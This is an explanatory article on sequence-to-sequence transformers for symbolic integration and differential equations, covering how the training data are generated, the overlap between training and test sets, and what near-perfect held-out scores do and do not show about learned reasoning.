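# Near-perfect accuracy of sequence-to-sequence models on synthetic mathematics: what it shows about learned reasoning

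## The models, the task and four explanations of a high score

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes in one string of symbols and produces another. Engineers developed such models for machine translation. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019), two researchers at Facebook, trained one to integrate functions. Their model was a transformer, the network design that also underlies ChatGPT. On test functions absent from its training data, its first answer was right 98.4% of the time. According to *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026), their work was the first use of a transformer to carry out symbolic mathematics directly. High scores on other tasks followed, and a later transformer reproduced one computationally demanding step of particle-physics calculations in 97 to 99% of cases.

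Researchers have disagreed from the start about what such scores show. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, compared the model to "the worst possible student in a calculus class", who understands neither the concepts nor the rules but has looked at 80 million examples and has a feeling for what integrals look like. Lample gave a kinder account in Quanta Magazine's *Symbolic Mathematics Finally Yields to Neural Networks*. He thought that the model finds clues in the symbols, much as people break an integral into sub-problems they recognise. A score of 98.4% is consistent with both descriptions, so choosing between them means examining what the network does and what integration requires.

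### From expressions to answers

Lample and Charton first turn each expression into a tree. Operators and functions sit at the branching points, and numbers and variables are the leaves. In 2 + 3 × (5 + 2), the operation that one carries out last is the first addition, so that + is the root. From it hang the number 2 and a ×; from the × hang 3 and a second +; from the second + hang 5 and 2. Writing down each node before whatever hangs from it, left before right, gives the string

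+ 2 × 3 + 5 2

This is prefix notation, which needs no brackets because + and × each take the next two complete expressions. The last + takes 5 and 2, the × takes 3 and that sum, and the first + takes 2 and that product.

The notation preserves the structure of an expression but not the numerical relationships within it. An integer becomes a sign and a row of digits, so 17 and 18 are just different strings to the network. Williamson (2023), in *Is Deep Learning a Useful Tool for the Pure Mathematician?*, makes the same point about a later transformer of Charton's that works on matrices, whose input does not indicate that 3.14 is close to 3.13, or even that the symbols stand for numbers. Equal expressions, such as 2 + 3 and 3 + 2, are also different inputs. Anything the network learns about size or equality must come from examples.

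Given an input string x, the transformer assigns a probability to every symbol that could open the answer. Given x and the first symbol, it assigns probabilities to the second, and so on until a symbol that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

Training starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A program then adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the logarithm of this product for the reference answers in the training pairs. For example, the integral of x is x²/2, or ÷ ^ x 2 2 in prefix notation (leaving out the signs of the integers), so the network predicts five symbols and then the end marker. The objective does not check whether the answer's derivative is x, and an equally correct answer in another form, such as ½ · x², gets no credit. If the network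 has learned any calculus, it did so because calculus helps predict the next symbol.

Greedy decoding gets an answer from the trained network by taking the most probable symbol at every step. Beam search instead keeps the k most probable partial answers, extends each of them by every possible symbol, keeps the k most probable results, and repeats until it has k finished candidates. The number k is the beam size, and Lample and Charton used 1, 10 and 50. SymPy, a computer algebra system (rule-based software for exact symbolic mathematics, like Mathematica or Maple), then differentiates each candidate and compares the result with the original function. The problem counts as solved if at least one candidate is correct.

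Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, express the same criterion as a failure rate. Fail@k is the share of problems for which none of the k candidates is correct. Fail@1 measures the network's own best answer, which the checker only grades. Fail@50 measures the network and checker together, since a problem counts as solved even if 49 of the 50 candidates are wrong.

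### Why integration is hard and checking is easy

Differentiation is mechanical because the rules for sums, products and compositions cover every way of building a function out of smaller ones. A program can work down the tree and apply one rule at each node. The derivative of x³ sin x, for example, is 3x² sin x + x³ cos x. Integration has no such rule for products. The integral of the same function is −x³ cos x + 3x² sin x + 6x cos x − 6 sin x, and these four terms can't be read off any single node of the tree. People integrate by drawing on a set of techniques and recognizing familiar forms. Someone who sees y·y′/√(y² + 1) will suspect that the answer contains √(y² + 1). Charton told Quanta Magazine that integration is "one of the most pattern recognition-like problems in math", which is why he and Lample thought it suited to a neural network.

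An elementary function is one built in finitely many steps from polynomials, roots, exponentials, trigonometric functions and their inverses. Its integral need not be elementary. The Risch algorithm, which Robert Risch devised in the late 1960s, decides whether the integral is elementary and, if so, finds it. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2023) outlines how the algorithm works. It rests on a theorem of Liouville's that any elementary integral has the form v₀ + c₁ log v₁ + … + cₘ log vₘ, where the c's are constants and the v's are built only from components of the original function. The algorithm treats a logarithm or exponential in the function as a new variable θ and splits the function into a polynomial in θ and a fraction R/b. For the polynomial, it writes an answer with unknown coefficients, differentiates it and solves for the coefficients.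 For the fraction, it first removes repeated factors from the denominator. It then finds the values of z at which R − z·b′ and b have a common root, and the integral is elementary exactly when all these values are constants. For example, take 1/(x log x), with θ = log x. Then R = 1/x, b = θ and b′ = 1/x, so R − z·b′ = (1 − z)/x. This vanishes at z = 1, which is a constant, and the integral is log(log x). For 1/log x, the expression is 1 − z/x, which vanishes at z = x. Since x is not a constant, 1/log x has no elementary integral. A full description of the algorithm takes more than a hundred pages, and no software implements all of it.

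The two functions differ only by a factor of x, yet only one has an elementary integral, so resemblance to a solved problem is a poor guide to whether a function can be integrated. Checking a proposed answer is far easier than finding one. As Davis explains, one differentiates the proposed answer, subtracts the original function and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero. No program can carry out that last test for every expression, but it is often straightforward in practice. Shafiq and colleagues, a little more cautiously, note that checking depends on good simplification software. Even so, integration is attractive for experiments because a program can produce solved problems by differentiating random functions and can mark answers without human help. Easy checking also means that a system that guesses well can be useful for integration if a checker tests its guesses.

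### What a test from the same source can show

The generator is the program that produces the problems and answers. A test is in-distribution if its problems come from the same generator as the training data, with the same probabilities, and out-of-distribution if the probabilities differ. Lample and Charton's 98.4% is an in-distribution score, measured on new problems drawn in the same way as the training problems.

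Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show why this matters with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer predicted shape, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use position. It could also have counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Shape, position and pixel count all give the right answer on in-distribution pictures, so no in-distribution test, however large, can show which one a network uses. Position and pixel count are shortcuts, meaning rules that work on the training distribution but do not define the task.

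Integration data may offer shortcuts too. Davis points out that the derivative of a nested function f(g(h(x))) is a product of three factors, which a given differentiation program will probably always write in the same order. The other five orders are equally correct. If neither the training data nor the test contains them, a network can depend on the usual order without lowering its test score.

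### Four explanations

The parties to the dispute over whether the integration model reasons do not mean the same thing by the word. For some, a system reasons if it solves problems that people solve by reasoning. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, meant the route to the answer when he told Quanta Magazine that experiments on such networks might reveal "the reasoning, instead of just the answer". Davis meant something broader when he denied that the result is evidence for "high-level reasoning in real-world situations". A model could reason in one of these senses and not in the others. Experiments cannot settle which sense is right, but they can test four narrower claims about how the model arrives at its answers.

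The least flattering explanation is retrieval of near-copies, in which the network has in effect stored many training problems and answers a new one by adapting the answer to an old one. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019) replaced all constants in Lample and Charton's data with a placeholder, ignored signs, and looked for each test problem in the training set. They found a match for about 25% of the problems made by differentiating random functions, 65% of those made by integrating random functions with existing software, and 76% of those made through integration by parts. Barket and colleagues regard this as a possible case of data leakage, in which the training set contains part of the test. Lample and Charton had already argued that 40 million examples cannot cover some 10³⁴ possible expressions. That rules out storing every problem,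 but the network could still have stored near-copies of the problems that the generator tends to produce. A stronger objection is that matches of this kind cannot explain the 98.4% score on the differentiated functions. Only about a quarter of those problems have a match, so the network must also solve about 98% of the rest.

Regularities in how the generator produces problems could also explain a high score. Differentiating a random function usually gives a problem much longer than its answer, about 70 symbols against 21 on average, and Lample and Charton say that a model trained on such data learns that integration shortens expressions. Length can only narrow the choice of answers, but the order of factors could help more. For example, the derivative of sin(sin x) is cos(sin x) · cos x, which still contains the inner function sin x. A network might learn to reverse the patterns produced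 by one differentiation program without learning to integrate anything else.

A network might also have partial rules, which are valid mathematics but cover only some of the inputs. The integral of k₁ ln(k₂x) is k₁x(ln(k₂x) − 1), so copying the two constants into a template is correct for every positive k₁ and k₂. Copying doesn't work for k₁ cos(k₂x), because its integral, (k₁/k₂) sin(k₂x), requires division. Unlike a shortcut, a partial rule stays correct for its own class of problems wherever they come from. The last explanation is a general procedure, which gives the right answer on every valid input. Risch's algorithm is an example, although a network's procedure need not resemble it.

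The four explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | New constants in a solved problem | Sum of two solved problems | New generator | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of near-copies | Right near stored examples, unreliable elsewhere | Wrong, unless the sum also has a near-copy | Accuracy falls towards the share of problems with near-copies | Stored templates that resemblance to the input selects |
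| Regularities of the generator | Little loss while the problem still looks typical | Right if the sum looks typical, otherwise wrong | Sharp fall, and recovery after training on the new data | Signals for length, order or format that steer the answer |
| Partial rules | No loss within a rule's class, regular errors outside it | Right only if the rules cover addition | Steady accuracy in each class; the average moves with the mix | Steps of the rule, and a test for when it applies |
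| General procedure | No loss | No loss | No loss | Steps of one method that serves all classes |

Retrieval and generator regularities both predict lower accuracy on problems from a new generator. One way to separate them is to delete every test problem that has a near-copy in the training set. Accuracy should then fall sharply if the model relies on retrieval, but hardly at all if it relies on generator regularities. Piotrowski and colleagues ran a similar test on a smaller network that puts polynomials into standard form. Between 5 and 15% of its test problems were training problems with the variables renamed. Without them, accuracy dropped by only 1 to 2%, so most of the network's success did not come from retrieving these near-copies.

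A model that makes errors may still have learned a general procedure. A person who knows long division can slip on forty-digit numbers, and a network of fixed size may do the same on long inputs, so mistakes on short problems are stronger evidence against a general procedure. Risch's algorithm can report that a function has no elementary integral, whereas the integration model, as Davis notes, always produces an answer. Any general procedure the model has could therefore cover at most the functions that have elementary integrals. A network may also encode a quantity that its answer does not depend on, so researchers who look for evidence inside the network have to alter that quantity and see whether the answer changes.

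Different explanations can also hold for different problems in the same test set. The same network might copy constants into a template for logarithms, rely on the order of factors in a long product, and adapt a stored answer for a cosine. A single accuracy percentage averages over these cases, so researchers have to examine each class of problem separately to find out which explanation holds.

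## How the problems and answers are generated

The generator determines which classes of problem a model is given, and how often. Lample and Charton start from random expressions, and each later step of their method makes some problems common and others rare.

### Drawing a random expression

An expression with n functions and operators is a tree with n internal nodes. Lample and Charton wanted every shape of tree to be equally likely, which tossing a coin at each node to choose between a function and an operator doesn't achieve. With two internal nodes, there are six shapes. If the top node is a function such as sin, it has one branch, and the node below it can be a function or an operator, which makes two shapes. If the top node is an operator such as +, the second node can be on the left or the right and can again be either kind, which makes four. A coin toss would give each group half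 of the probability, so each of the first two shapes would appear twice as often as each of the other four.

The remedy is to count the trees in advance. Let T(s, m) be the number of ways to finish a tree that has s empty places and m internal nodes still to come. The first empty place can become a leaf, a function or an operator, so

T(s, m) = T(s − 1, m) + T(s, m − 1) + T(s + 1, m − 1),

with T(0, m) = 0 for m > 0, and T(s, 0) = 1. The program starts with one empty place. At each step it picks the position and type of the next internal node, with a probability proportional to the number of trees that the choice leaves open, and turns any empty places that it skipped into leaves. For two nodes, T(1, 2) = T(0, 2) + T(1, 1) + T(2, 1) = 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The top node is therefore a function with probability 2/6 and an operator with probability 4/6, and each of the six shapes has probability 1/6.

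The program then fills in the shape, choosing an operator or function for each internal node and a value for each leaf. In the experiments, trees had up to 15 internal nodes. The program chose from four operators (+, −, × and ÷) and 15 functions (exp, log, the square root, and the trigonometric and hyperbolic functions with their inverses). A leaf could be x or a nonzero integer from −5 to 5, which makes 11 possible values.

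Write p₁ = 15, p₂ = 4 and L = 11, and let Eₙ be the number of expressions with exactly n internal nodes. An expression with one node is either a function of a leaf, with 15 × 11 = 165 possibilities, or an operator between two leaves, with 4 × 11² = 484. Hence E₁ = 649. From n = 2 on,

(n + 1)Eₙ = (p₁ + 2Lp₂)(2n − 1)Eₙ₋₁ − p₁²(n − 2)Eₙ₋₂.

At n = 2 the last term is zero, which leaves 3E₂ = 103 × 3 × 649, or E₂ = 66,847. A direct count gives the same total, with 2,475 expressions that have two functions, 21,780 that have one function and one operator, and 42,592 that have two operators. Lample and Charton print p₁ instead of p₁² in the last term. This error first changes the result at n = 3, where their version gives 8,604,117.5 instead of 8,570,045. At n = 15 the correct recurrence gives about 5 × 10³³, in line with their figure of 10³⁴ possible expressions.

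That figure overstates the variety of the problems. Of the 649 expressions with one node, 550 are constants such as sin 3 or 2 + 5, and x + 3 and 3 + x count as two. Expressions are also not equally likely, even when all shapes are. If the program picks functions, operators and leaves uniformly, sin x has a probability of 1/330 among one-node expressions and x + x has a probability of 1/968, because there are more ways to fill in the second shape. Lample and Charton describe a variant that accounts for the number of ways to fill in each shape, and they also allow for weights that would make, for example, addition more common than division. None of these distributions is the mathematically correct one, so the designer of the generator has to decide what "a random function" means.

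### Three ways to make integration pairs

Forward generation uses the random expression as the problem. SymPy tries to integrate it, and the program keeps the pair if SymPy succeeds. For example, arccos x has the integral x arccos x − √(1 − x²), so a problem of two symbols gets an answer of eleven (not counting the signs of the integers). The program discards functions without an elementary integral, such as exp(x²), but also functions whose elementary integral SymPy can't find. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (Desmond, 2026) gives an extreme case. The function ((2x + 1)eˣ + 1) / (2√(x + e⁻ˣ)) is the derivative of eˣ√(x + e⁻ˣ), yet SymPy, Mathematica and four other systems all fail to integrate it, so forward generation with any of them would discard this problem. Forward generation is also slow, since integrating long expressions takes time.

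Backward generation uses the random expression as the answer and differentiates it. If the program draws x tan(eˣ/x), the problem is

tan(eˣ/x) + (x − 1)eˣ / (x cos²(eˣ/x)).

This is fast, it always works, and it doesn't depend on what existing software can integrate. Its weakness is that some simple problems almost never come up. To produce x³ sin x, the program would have to draw

−x³ cos x + 3x² sin x + 6x cos x − 6 sin x,

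which has 15 operators by Lample and Charton's count. Differentiating these four terms gives seven, and six of the seven cancel in pairs. The cancellation needs every coefficient to be right. With −5 sin x at the end instead of −6 sin x, the derivative is x³ sin x + cos x, a different problem. There are many equivalent ways to write the answer, but even a million of them would be a negligible share of 10³³ expressions. A random sum usually has a derivative in which most of the terms survive, so backward problems tend to be long.

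Desmond's study lists all expressions of up to 8, 9 or 10 nodes (leaves included) for five sets of operators, and counts how many have a derivative that is also on the list. At the largest sizes, the share is between 3 and 8% for four of the sets, and 17% for a small set of arithmetic, powers and the logarithm. The exact percentages depend on how one measures size, but if short answers rarely have short derivatives, forward and backward generation with the same size limit will mostly produce different problems.

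The third method, integration by parts, fills some of the gap without using an integrator. For functions F and G with derivatives f and g,

∫Fg = FG − ∫fG.

The program draws F and G at random, with derivatives f and g, and looks for fG among the problems it has already solved. For example, if F = x + √2 and G = tan x, then f = 1 and g = 1/cos² x, so fG is tan x. If the data already contain tan x with its integral −log(cos x), the program can add the problem (x + √2)/cos² x with the answer (x + √2) tan x + log(cos x). Each new pair can help solve another problem. Integrating x³ sin x requires the integral of x² cos x, which requires that of x sin x, which requires that of cos x. The program can reach x¹⁰ sin x by repeating these steps. However, it can only build on integrals it already has, and Piotrowski and colleagues found that the overlap between training and test problems was largest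 for this method.

### Differential equations

Lample and Charton also trained models to solve differential equations, which relate an unknown function y to its derivatives. They generate these backward as well. The program draws a random expression, such as x log(3/x), and replaces one leaf by a constant c. This gives a whole family of solutions, y = x log(c/x). Solving for c gives

c = x·e^(y/x).

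Since c is constant, the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to x must be zero:

e^(y/x) · (1 + y′ − y/x) = 0.

The exponential is never zero, so the program can drop it. Multiplying by x then gives the problem, xy′ − y + x = 0, whose answer is the family of functions the program started from. The program can always solve for c because c occupies a single leaf and all the functions and operators have inverses. It could not solve for c in c·log(x + c), where c appears twice.

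To generate a second-order equation, the program starts from a solution with two constants and eliminates them one at a time. For example, it rearranges y = c₁eˣ + c₂e⁻ˣ to get c₂ = y·eˣ − c₁e²ˣ. Differentiating and solving for c₁ gives c₁ = ½e⁻ˣ(y′ + y), and differentiating again gives y″ − y = 0. The second elimination works only about half the time, and the program skips the cases where it fails, so the data include only second-order equations that this method can produce.

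### Lengths and simplification

Lample and Charton's datasets differ strongly in length. They drop expressions of more than 512 symbols, which affects the longest entries.

| Data | Training pairs | Mean length of problem | Mean length of answer | Longest problem | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 18.9 | 49.6 | 69 | 508 |
| Backward | 40 million | 70.2 | 21.3 | 450 | 75 |
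| By parts | 20 million | 17.5 | 26.4 | 226 | 206 |
| First-order equations | 40 million | 123.6 | 23.0 | 508 | 474 |
| Second-order equations | 40 million | 149.1 | 24.3 | 508 | 335 |

Forward and backward data have opposite regularities, and models trained on one often fail on the other. Mixing the two doesn't necessarily remove these regularities. A problem of 200 symbols in the mixture can't be a forward problem, because the longest forward problem has 69, so a network could learn to expect a short answer whenever the problem is long. Barket and colleagues similarly question whether training on all three kinds of data removes the bias or just teaches the network both patterns.

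The program also simplifies expressions before adding them to the dataset. It rewrites 2 + (x + 3) and 3 + (2 + x) as x + 5, log(e^(x+3)) as x + 3, and cos² x + sin² x as 1. It does not reduce √((x − 1)²) to x − 1, because x − 1 may be negative. It discards expressions that contain impossible constants, such as log 0 or √−2. For differential equations, it also absorbs numbers into the free constants, even where the old and new forms are not strictly equivalent. Simplification shortens the sequences, and the network doesn't have to learn many ways to write the same answer.

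Some of the rewriting removes clues that a network might have used. One of Lample and Charton's problems is to integrate

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1).

The answer is arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). Applying the chain rule directly would put 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)² under the root, leaving the inner function visible. Here the square is multiplied out, so the network can't copy the inner function into its answer.

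Yet simplification also makes the problems more uniform, since one program puts them all in its standard form. A network trained only on x + 5 gets no practice in recognising that 2 + (x + 3) is the same thing. Davis's example of an easy problem that looks hard is integrating sin²(e^(eˣ)) + cos²(e^(eˣ)), which equals 1 and so has the integral x. A random draw is very unlikely to produce this expression, and if one did, the program would reduce it to 1 before it reached the network. Near-perfect scores on simplified data are therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise equal expressions.

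### Generators built on the theory of integration

Barket, England and Gerhard tried to fix several of these flaws: the biased lengths, the many problems that differ only in their coefficients, and the waste in forward generation, where most long random functions have no elementary integral. Their first generator, from 2023, runs part of Risch's algorithm in reverse. It fixes the denominator b of a fraction R/b and then chooses R so that the fraction passes the algorithm's test, which requires that R − z·b′ and b share a root only when z is a constant.

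For a small example, take the integrand a(x)/b, where b = θ + 1, θ = log x, and a(x) is an unknown function. Since b′ = 1/x, the expression a(x) − z·b′ is zero at z = x·a(x). This root is constant only if a(x) = C/x for some number C. So C/(x(log x + 1)) has the elementary integral C·log(log x + 1) for every C. The 2023 paper applies the same method to the larger denominator (θ + 1)(θ − 3)(θ² + 1) and obtains a family with four free constants.

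If the problems in a family differed only in their constants, the data would again contain near-copies. Repeated factors in the denominator help because they allow more variation. With b = (θ + 1)(θ + x)², one part of the numerator can be any rational function of x, long or short, and the program adjusts the rest to fit. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, Barket and colleagues found that the problem and the answer differed by fewer than 10 symbols in 86% of cases, compared with 29% for forward, 9% for backward and 65% for by-parts data. After they replaced all coefficients with a placeholder, 97% of the sample was still unique. This is encouraging, but not directly comparable with the overlaps that Piotrowski and colleagues measured against the full training data, since matches become more likely as a dataset grows.

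This generator produces no roots, can't easily handle factors above the second degree in θ, and can't produce fractions that contain nested logarithms or exponentials. For the part of an expression that is a polynomial in θ, it amounts to backward generation.

Barket, England and Gerhard (2024), in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, took a simpler route. They start from a gap in backward data. The derivative of 1/log x + 1/log² x is

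−1/(x log² x) − 2/(x log³ x),

in which log x appears squared and cubed in the denominators but never to the first power. A term 1/(x log x) arises only if the answer also contains log(log x), and a random draw will rarely add the matching logarithm. The Liouville generator composes answers of the form that Liouville's theorem prescribes. It draws a fraction N/D, adds multiples of the logarithms of some factors of D and of some other expressions, and differentiates the sum.

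In the example, D is log² x, N is log x + 1, and the extra term is log(log x). The program can also put the problem and the answer over common denominators, which turns the problem into (log² x − log x − 2)/(x log³ x) and the answer into (log² x · log(log x) + log x + 1)/log² x. This tends to shorten problems and lengthen answers, which offsets part of the bias of backward generation. In a sample of 100,000 problems, no two were the same, even ignoring coefficients. The generator also handles nested functions and denominators such as log³ x + x, neither of which its predecessor could handle.

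This is still backward generation, with a better choice of answers. Ordinary backward generation could draw the same answers if its trees were large enough, so the method mainly changes how often each kind of problem appears. As Barket and colleagues acknowledge, problems like Davis's remain improbable. Problems are still generally longer than their answers, and none of the generators fills the gap between this data and forward data, which consists of problems whose answers are moderately longer than the problems themselves.

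### Problems that people bring

Barket and colleagues advise against nesting functions more than two deep, so that the output looks realistic. They base this advice on the experience of Gerhard, who works at Maplesoft, the company that makes Maple. Maplesoft also has a more direct record of what people want to integrate, because it tests new versions of its software on a suite of 47,745 problems. The suite came partly from users' requests and bug reports, so it probably overrepresents problems that once caused trouble.

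In 8,174 of these problems, both the function and its integral are elementary. Barket and colleagues report that about a quarter of these functions contain roots, which their Risch-based generator can't produce, and that 558 contain complex numbers, which Lample and Charton filter out. Logarithms appear in 756 of the functions but in 3,136 of the integrals. The functions average 2.59 operands and their integrals 6.52, although a few huge integrals, one with 300 operands, raise the second average. These averages suggest short problems with longer answers, as in forward data, whereas Barket and colleagues suggested in 2024 that pairs of similar length are arguably more common in practice. However, operands are a cruder measure of length than symbols.

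RUBI, an integrator that applies thousands of fixed rules, comes with another 72,401 problems, many of them from textbooks and papers. Desmond's lists, which cover every short expression for two of the operator sets, solve only 184 of them. The rest mostly involve longer expressions or other functions, so a list can cover every short expression and still miss most textbook problems. Neither collection is large enough to train a network like Lample and Charton's, but both can serve as tests that don't depend on a generator.

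Barket and colleagues have used the Maple suite in this way for a different task. England explains in *Machine Learning Symbolic Integration Algorithm Selection* that Maple tries 12 integration methods in a fixed order until one works. In *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines* (2024), Barket, England and colleagues trained transformers to predict which methods would succeed on a given function. Their 1.5 million training examples came equally from six generators: the three from 2019, the Risch-based and Liouville generators, and one that substitutes a function into a known integral. On new examples from the same six generators, the predictions were right between 93 and 99% of the time, depending on the method.

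Barket, England and Gerhard (2025), in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, then ranked the methods by the size of the answer each would give. For r² cos² x + r² sin² x, for example, Maple's fixed order leads to a sum of two bracketed expressions, while the network chose a method that returns r²x. A bad choice wastes time or gives a clumsy answer, but Maple still does the integration, so the result doesn't show whether the newer data would improve a network that writes integrals itself.

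The training set had a million examples, again split evenly among the six generators. Before training, the program replaced most numbers with placeholders and deleted the duplicates this created, so near-copies could not inflate the score in the way Piotrowski and colleagues had feared. The best network, a transformer that receives each symbol's position in the tree, picked the best method for nearly 90% of 70,000 held-out problems. On 13,040 problems from the Maple suite, some with non-elementary functions, it picked the best method for 73%. For 80% of the Maple problems, its answer was at most 10% larger than the smallest possible one, which is 17 percentage points better than Maple's own order.

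Of the problems the network got wrong in the suite, 57% had letters as coefficients, like the a and b in ax² + b. None of the training problems did, and for the test Barket and colleagues had to replace each letter with a placeholder for a number. They take the 57% as a reason to generate problems with such coefficients. Showing that the letters cause the errors would also require knowing how common they are among the problems the network got right.

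## Held-out scores and the comparison with computer algebra

Lample and Charton tested their models on 5,000 held-out problems of each kind, which came from the same generator as the training data but were absent from it. Their network had six layers and represented each symbol by 512 numbers, and larger networks did no better. These are the percentages of problems it solved:

| Beam size | Forward | Backward | By parts | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
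|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 77.6 | 43.0 |
| 10 | 95.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 90.5 | 73.0 |
| 50 | 96.2 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 94.0 | 81.2 |

The by-parts scores come from a model trained on both backward and by-parts data. Each of the other columns uses a single kind of data for both training and testing.

A wider beam gives the checker more candidates to choose from. This makes little difference for integration, where failures on backward problems fall from 80 to 15, but a large one for second-order differential equations. With one attempt, the model solves 2,150 of these equations, fewer than half. With fifty, it solves 4,060, so nearly half of its successes depend on a checker to pick out the right answer.

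Lample and Charton think the beam matters so much here because second-order equations have many equivalent solutions. Even the first-order equation xy′ − y + x = 0 has several. The reference answer is x log(c/x), but the network may write x log c − x log x, which is the same function, or cx − x log x, which is the same family with the constant renamed. The checker accepts both because it substitutes the answer into the equation and tests whether the result is zero. A network that divides its probability among several such forms might begin with one form and end with another when it picks one symbol at a time. That would explain the low score at beam size 1, but Lample and Charton did not test it.

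Other sequence-to-sequence models have reached similar scores on narrower tasks. Piotrowski and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a type of network that reads symbols one at a time and was used for translation before the transformer, to multiply out polynomials and collect the terms. For example, it had to turn (x + 2)(2x + 1) + (y + 1) into 2x² + 5x + y + 3. With one variable, the constants 0 and 1, and only addition and multiplication, 99.2% of its answers were right. The same network design scored lower when the generator used more symbols, with 88.2% for three variables and 71.8% for three variables, powers and the constant 2.

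Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, used only 12,122 functions, each a product of up to five simple functions such as x, sin x and √x. They differentiated each product to make a pair of problem and answer, trained eight networks on four fifths of the pairs, and tested them on the other 2,425. The best network solved 98.80%. Accepting any of the eight networks' answers that passed a check by differentiation raised this to 99.79%, leaving five failures. The data contain families of very similar problems. For example, differentiating cosⁿ x / x gives the problem −cosⁿ⁻¹ x · (cos x + n·x·sin x)/x², and the data include both n = 3 and n = 4. With such a regular generator, fewer than 10,000 training examples were enough for a near-perfect score.

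### What a score on 5,000 problems certifies

With 80 failures in 5,000 problems, the usual margin of sampling error is about 0.35 percentage points. The model should therefore solve between 98 and 99% of a million new problems drawn from the backward generator. This result holds whatever the network does internally, and it is enough for anyone whose problems come from that generator.

The guarantee covers an average in which each class of problem counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose that the generator produces a certain class of problem once in 10,000 draws. The expected number in a test of 5,000 is

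5,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.5,

and the chance that the test contains none at all is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. Even if the model fails on every problem of this class, its true accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, far less than the sampling error. The training set of 40 million pairs would contain about 4,000 examples of the class, so the network may well have learned to solve it, but the score doesn't reveal whether it did. A larger test would help with this class. It would not help with x³ sin x, which the backward generator almost never produces.

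The same arithmetic limits what one can infer from the errors. A model that scores 98.4% might slip at random on about one problem in 60, or it might fail every time on 160 classes of problem that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and solve everything else. The first model would be reliable on any kind of problem if one asked it several times in slightly different ways, while the second would have systematic gaps.

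### Near-copies in the test sets

Because 4 × 10⁷ training examples cannot cover 10³⁴ possible expressions, Lample and Charton infer that their model generalizes well. If all expressions were equally likely, the chance of finding a given one in the training set would be about 4 in 10²⁷.

But a network that relies on near-copies doesn't need an exact match. If one replaces the ten integers with a single placeholder, a leaf has two possible values instead of eleven, and the corrected recurrence for counting expressions gives about 9 × 10²⁴ templates with 15 functions and operators. However, there are only 52,670 templates with three functions and operators, and the training sets contain 20 or 40 million pairs, so a short test problem will often share its template with a training problem.

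The audit by Piotrowski and colleagues shows how often this happens. These are the shares of test problems that have no match in the training set:

| Data | Test problems | New, ignoring constants | New, ignoring constants and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 9,319 | 80% | 75% |
| Forward | 9,986 | 44% | 35% |
| By parts | 7,777 | 30% | 24% |

So the estimate of 10³⁴ says little about how unfamiliar the test problems are.

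A match is not proof of copying, because the network still has to get the constants right, and these can change the whole form of the answer. The three functions below share a template:

- 1/(x² + 4x + 3) has the integral ½ log((x + 1)/(x + 3)).
- 1/(x² + 4x + 4) has the integral −1/(x + 2).
- 1/(x² + 4x + 5) has the integral arctan(x + 2).

A network that had stored the third answer and adjusted its numbers would fail on the other two. A network must in some way respond to whether the denominator has two roots, one or none to choose between a logarithm, a fraction and an arctangent. Constants are also a common source of error. In the polynomial experiments, 18 to 64% of the wrong answers were wrong only in their constants, which were usually too small.

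The matches can explain only part of the scores in all three kinds of data. Even if the model solved every test problem that had a match and made all its errors on the new ones, it would still have solved about 82% of the new forward problems and 87% of the new by-parts problems at beam size 1, compared with 98% of the new backward problems. These figures are approximate because the audited files are larger than the 5,000-problem tests. They are also lower bounds, because some errors presumably fell on problems with a match.

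Results from smaller networks give no sign that overlap drives the scores. Piotrowski and colleagues trained their LSTM on the integration data for about an hour, and it solved 18.4% of backward, 14.8% of forward and 17.7% of by-parts problems. A larger LSTM, trained for two hours, solved 67.7%, 55.7% and 64.5%. Both networks did slightly worse on the by-parts data than on the backward data, even though near-copies are three times as common in the by-parts data. If near-copies made the problems easy, the by-parts scores should have been much higher. The datasets also differ in size and problem length, so this is not a controlled experiment.

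The audit uses a strict definition of resemblance, so it counts x cos x as new even if the training set contains x sin x, whose integral has almost the same form. A network could also adapt the stored answer for one such problem to the other. Ruling this out would require removing similar problems from the training data by some broader measure and retraining the model.

### The comparison with Mathematica, Maple and Matlab

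Lample and Charton also gave 500 of their test problems to commercial software. They used backward problems for integration, because existing software can, by construction, solve the forward problems.

| System | Integration (%) | First-order equations (%) | Second-order equations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, beam size 1 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 40.8 |
| Model, beam size 10 | 99.6 | 94.0 | 73.2 |
| Model, beam size 50 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 81.0 |
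| Mathematica, 30 seconds | 84.0 | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| Maple | 67.4 | – | – |
| Matlab | 65.2 | – | – |

When each gives one answer, the model integrates 72 more of the 500 functions than Mathematica does, a difference far too large to be due to chance. On second-order equations, Mathematica leads by 20 percentage points, and the model overtakes it only by using beam search and the checker.

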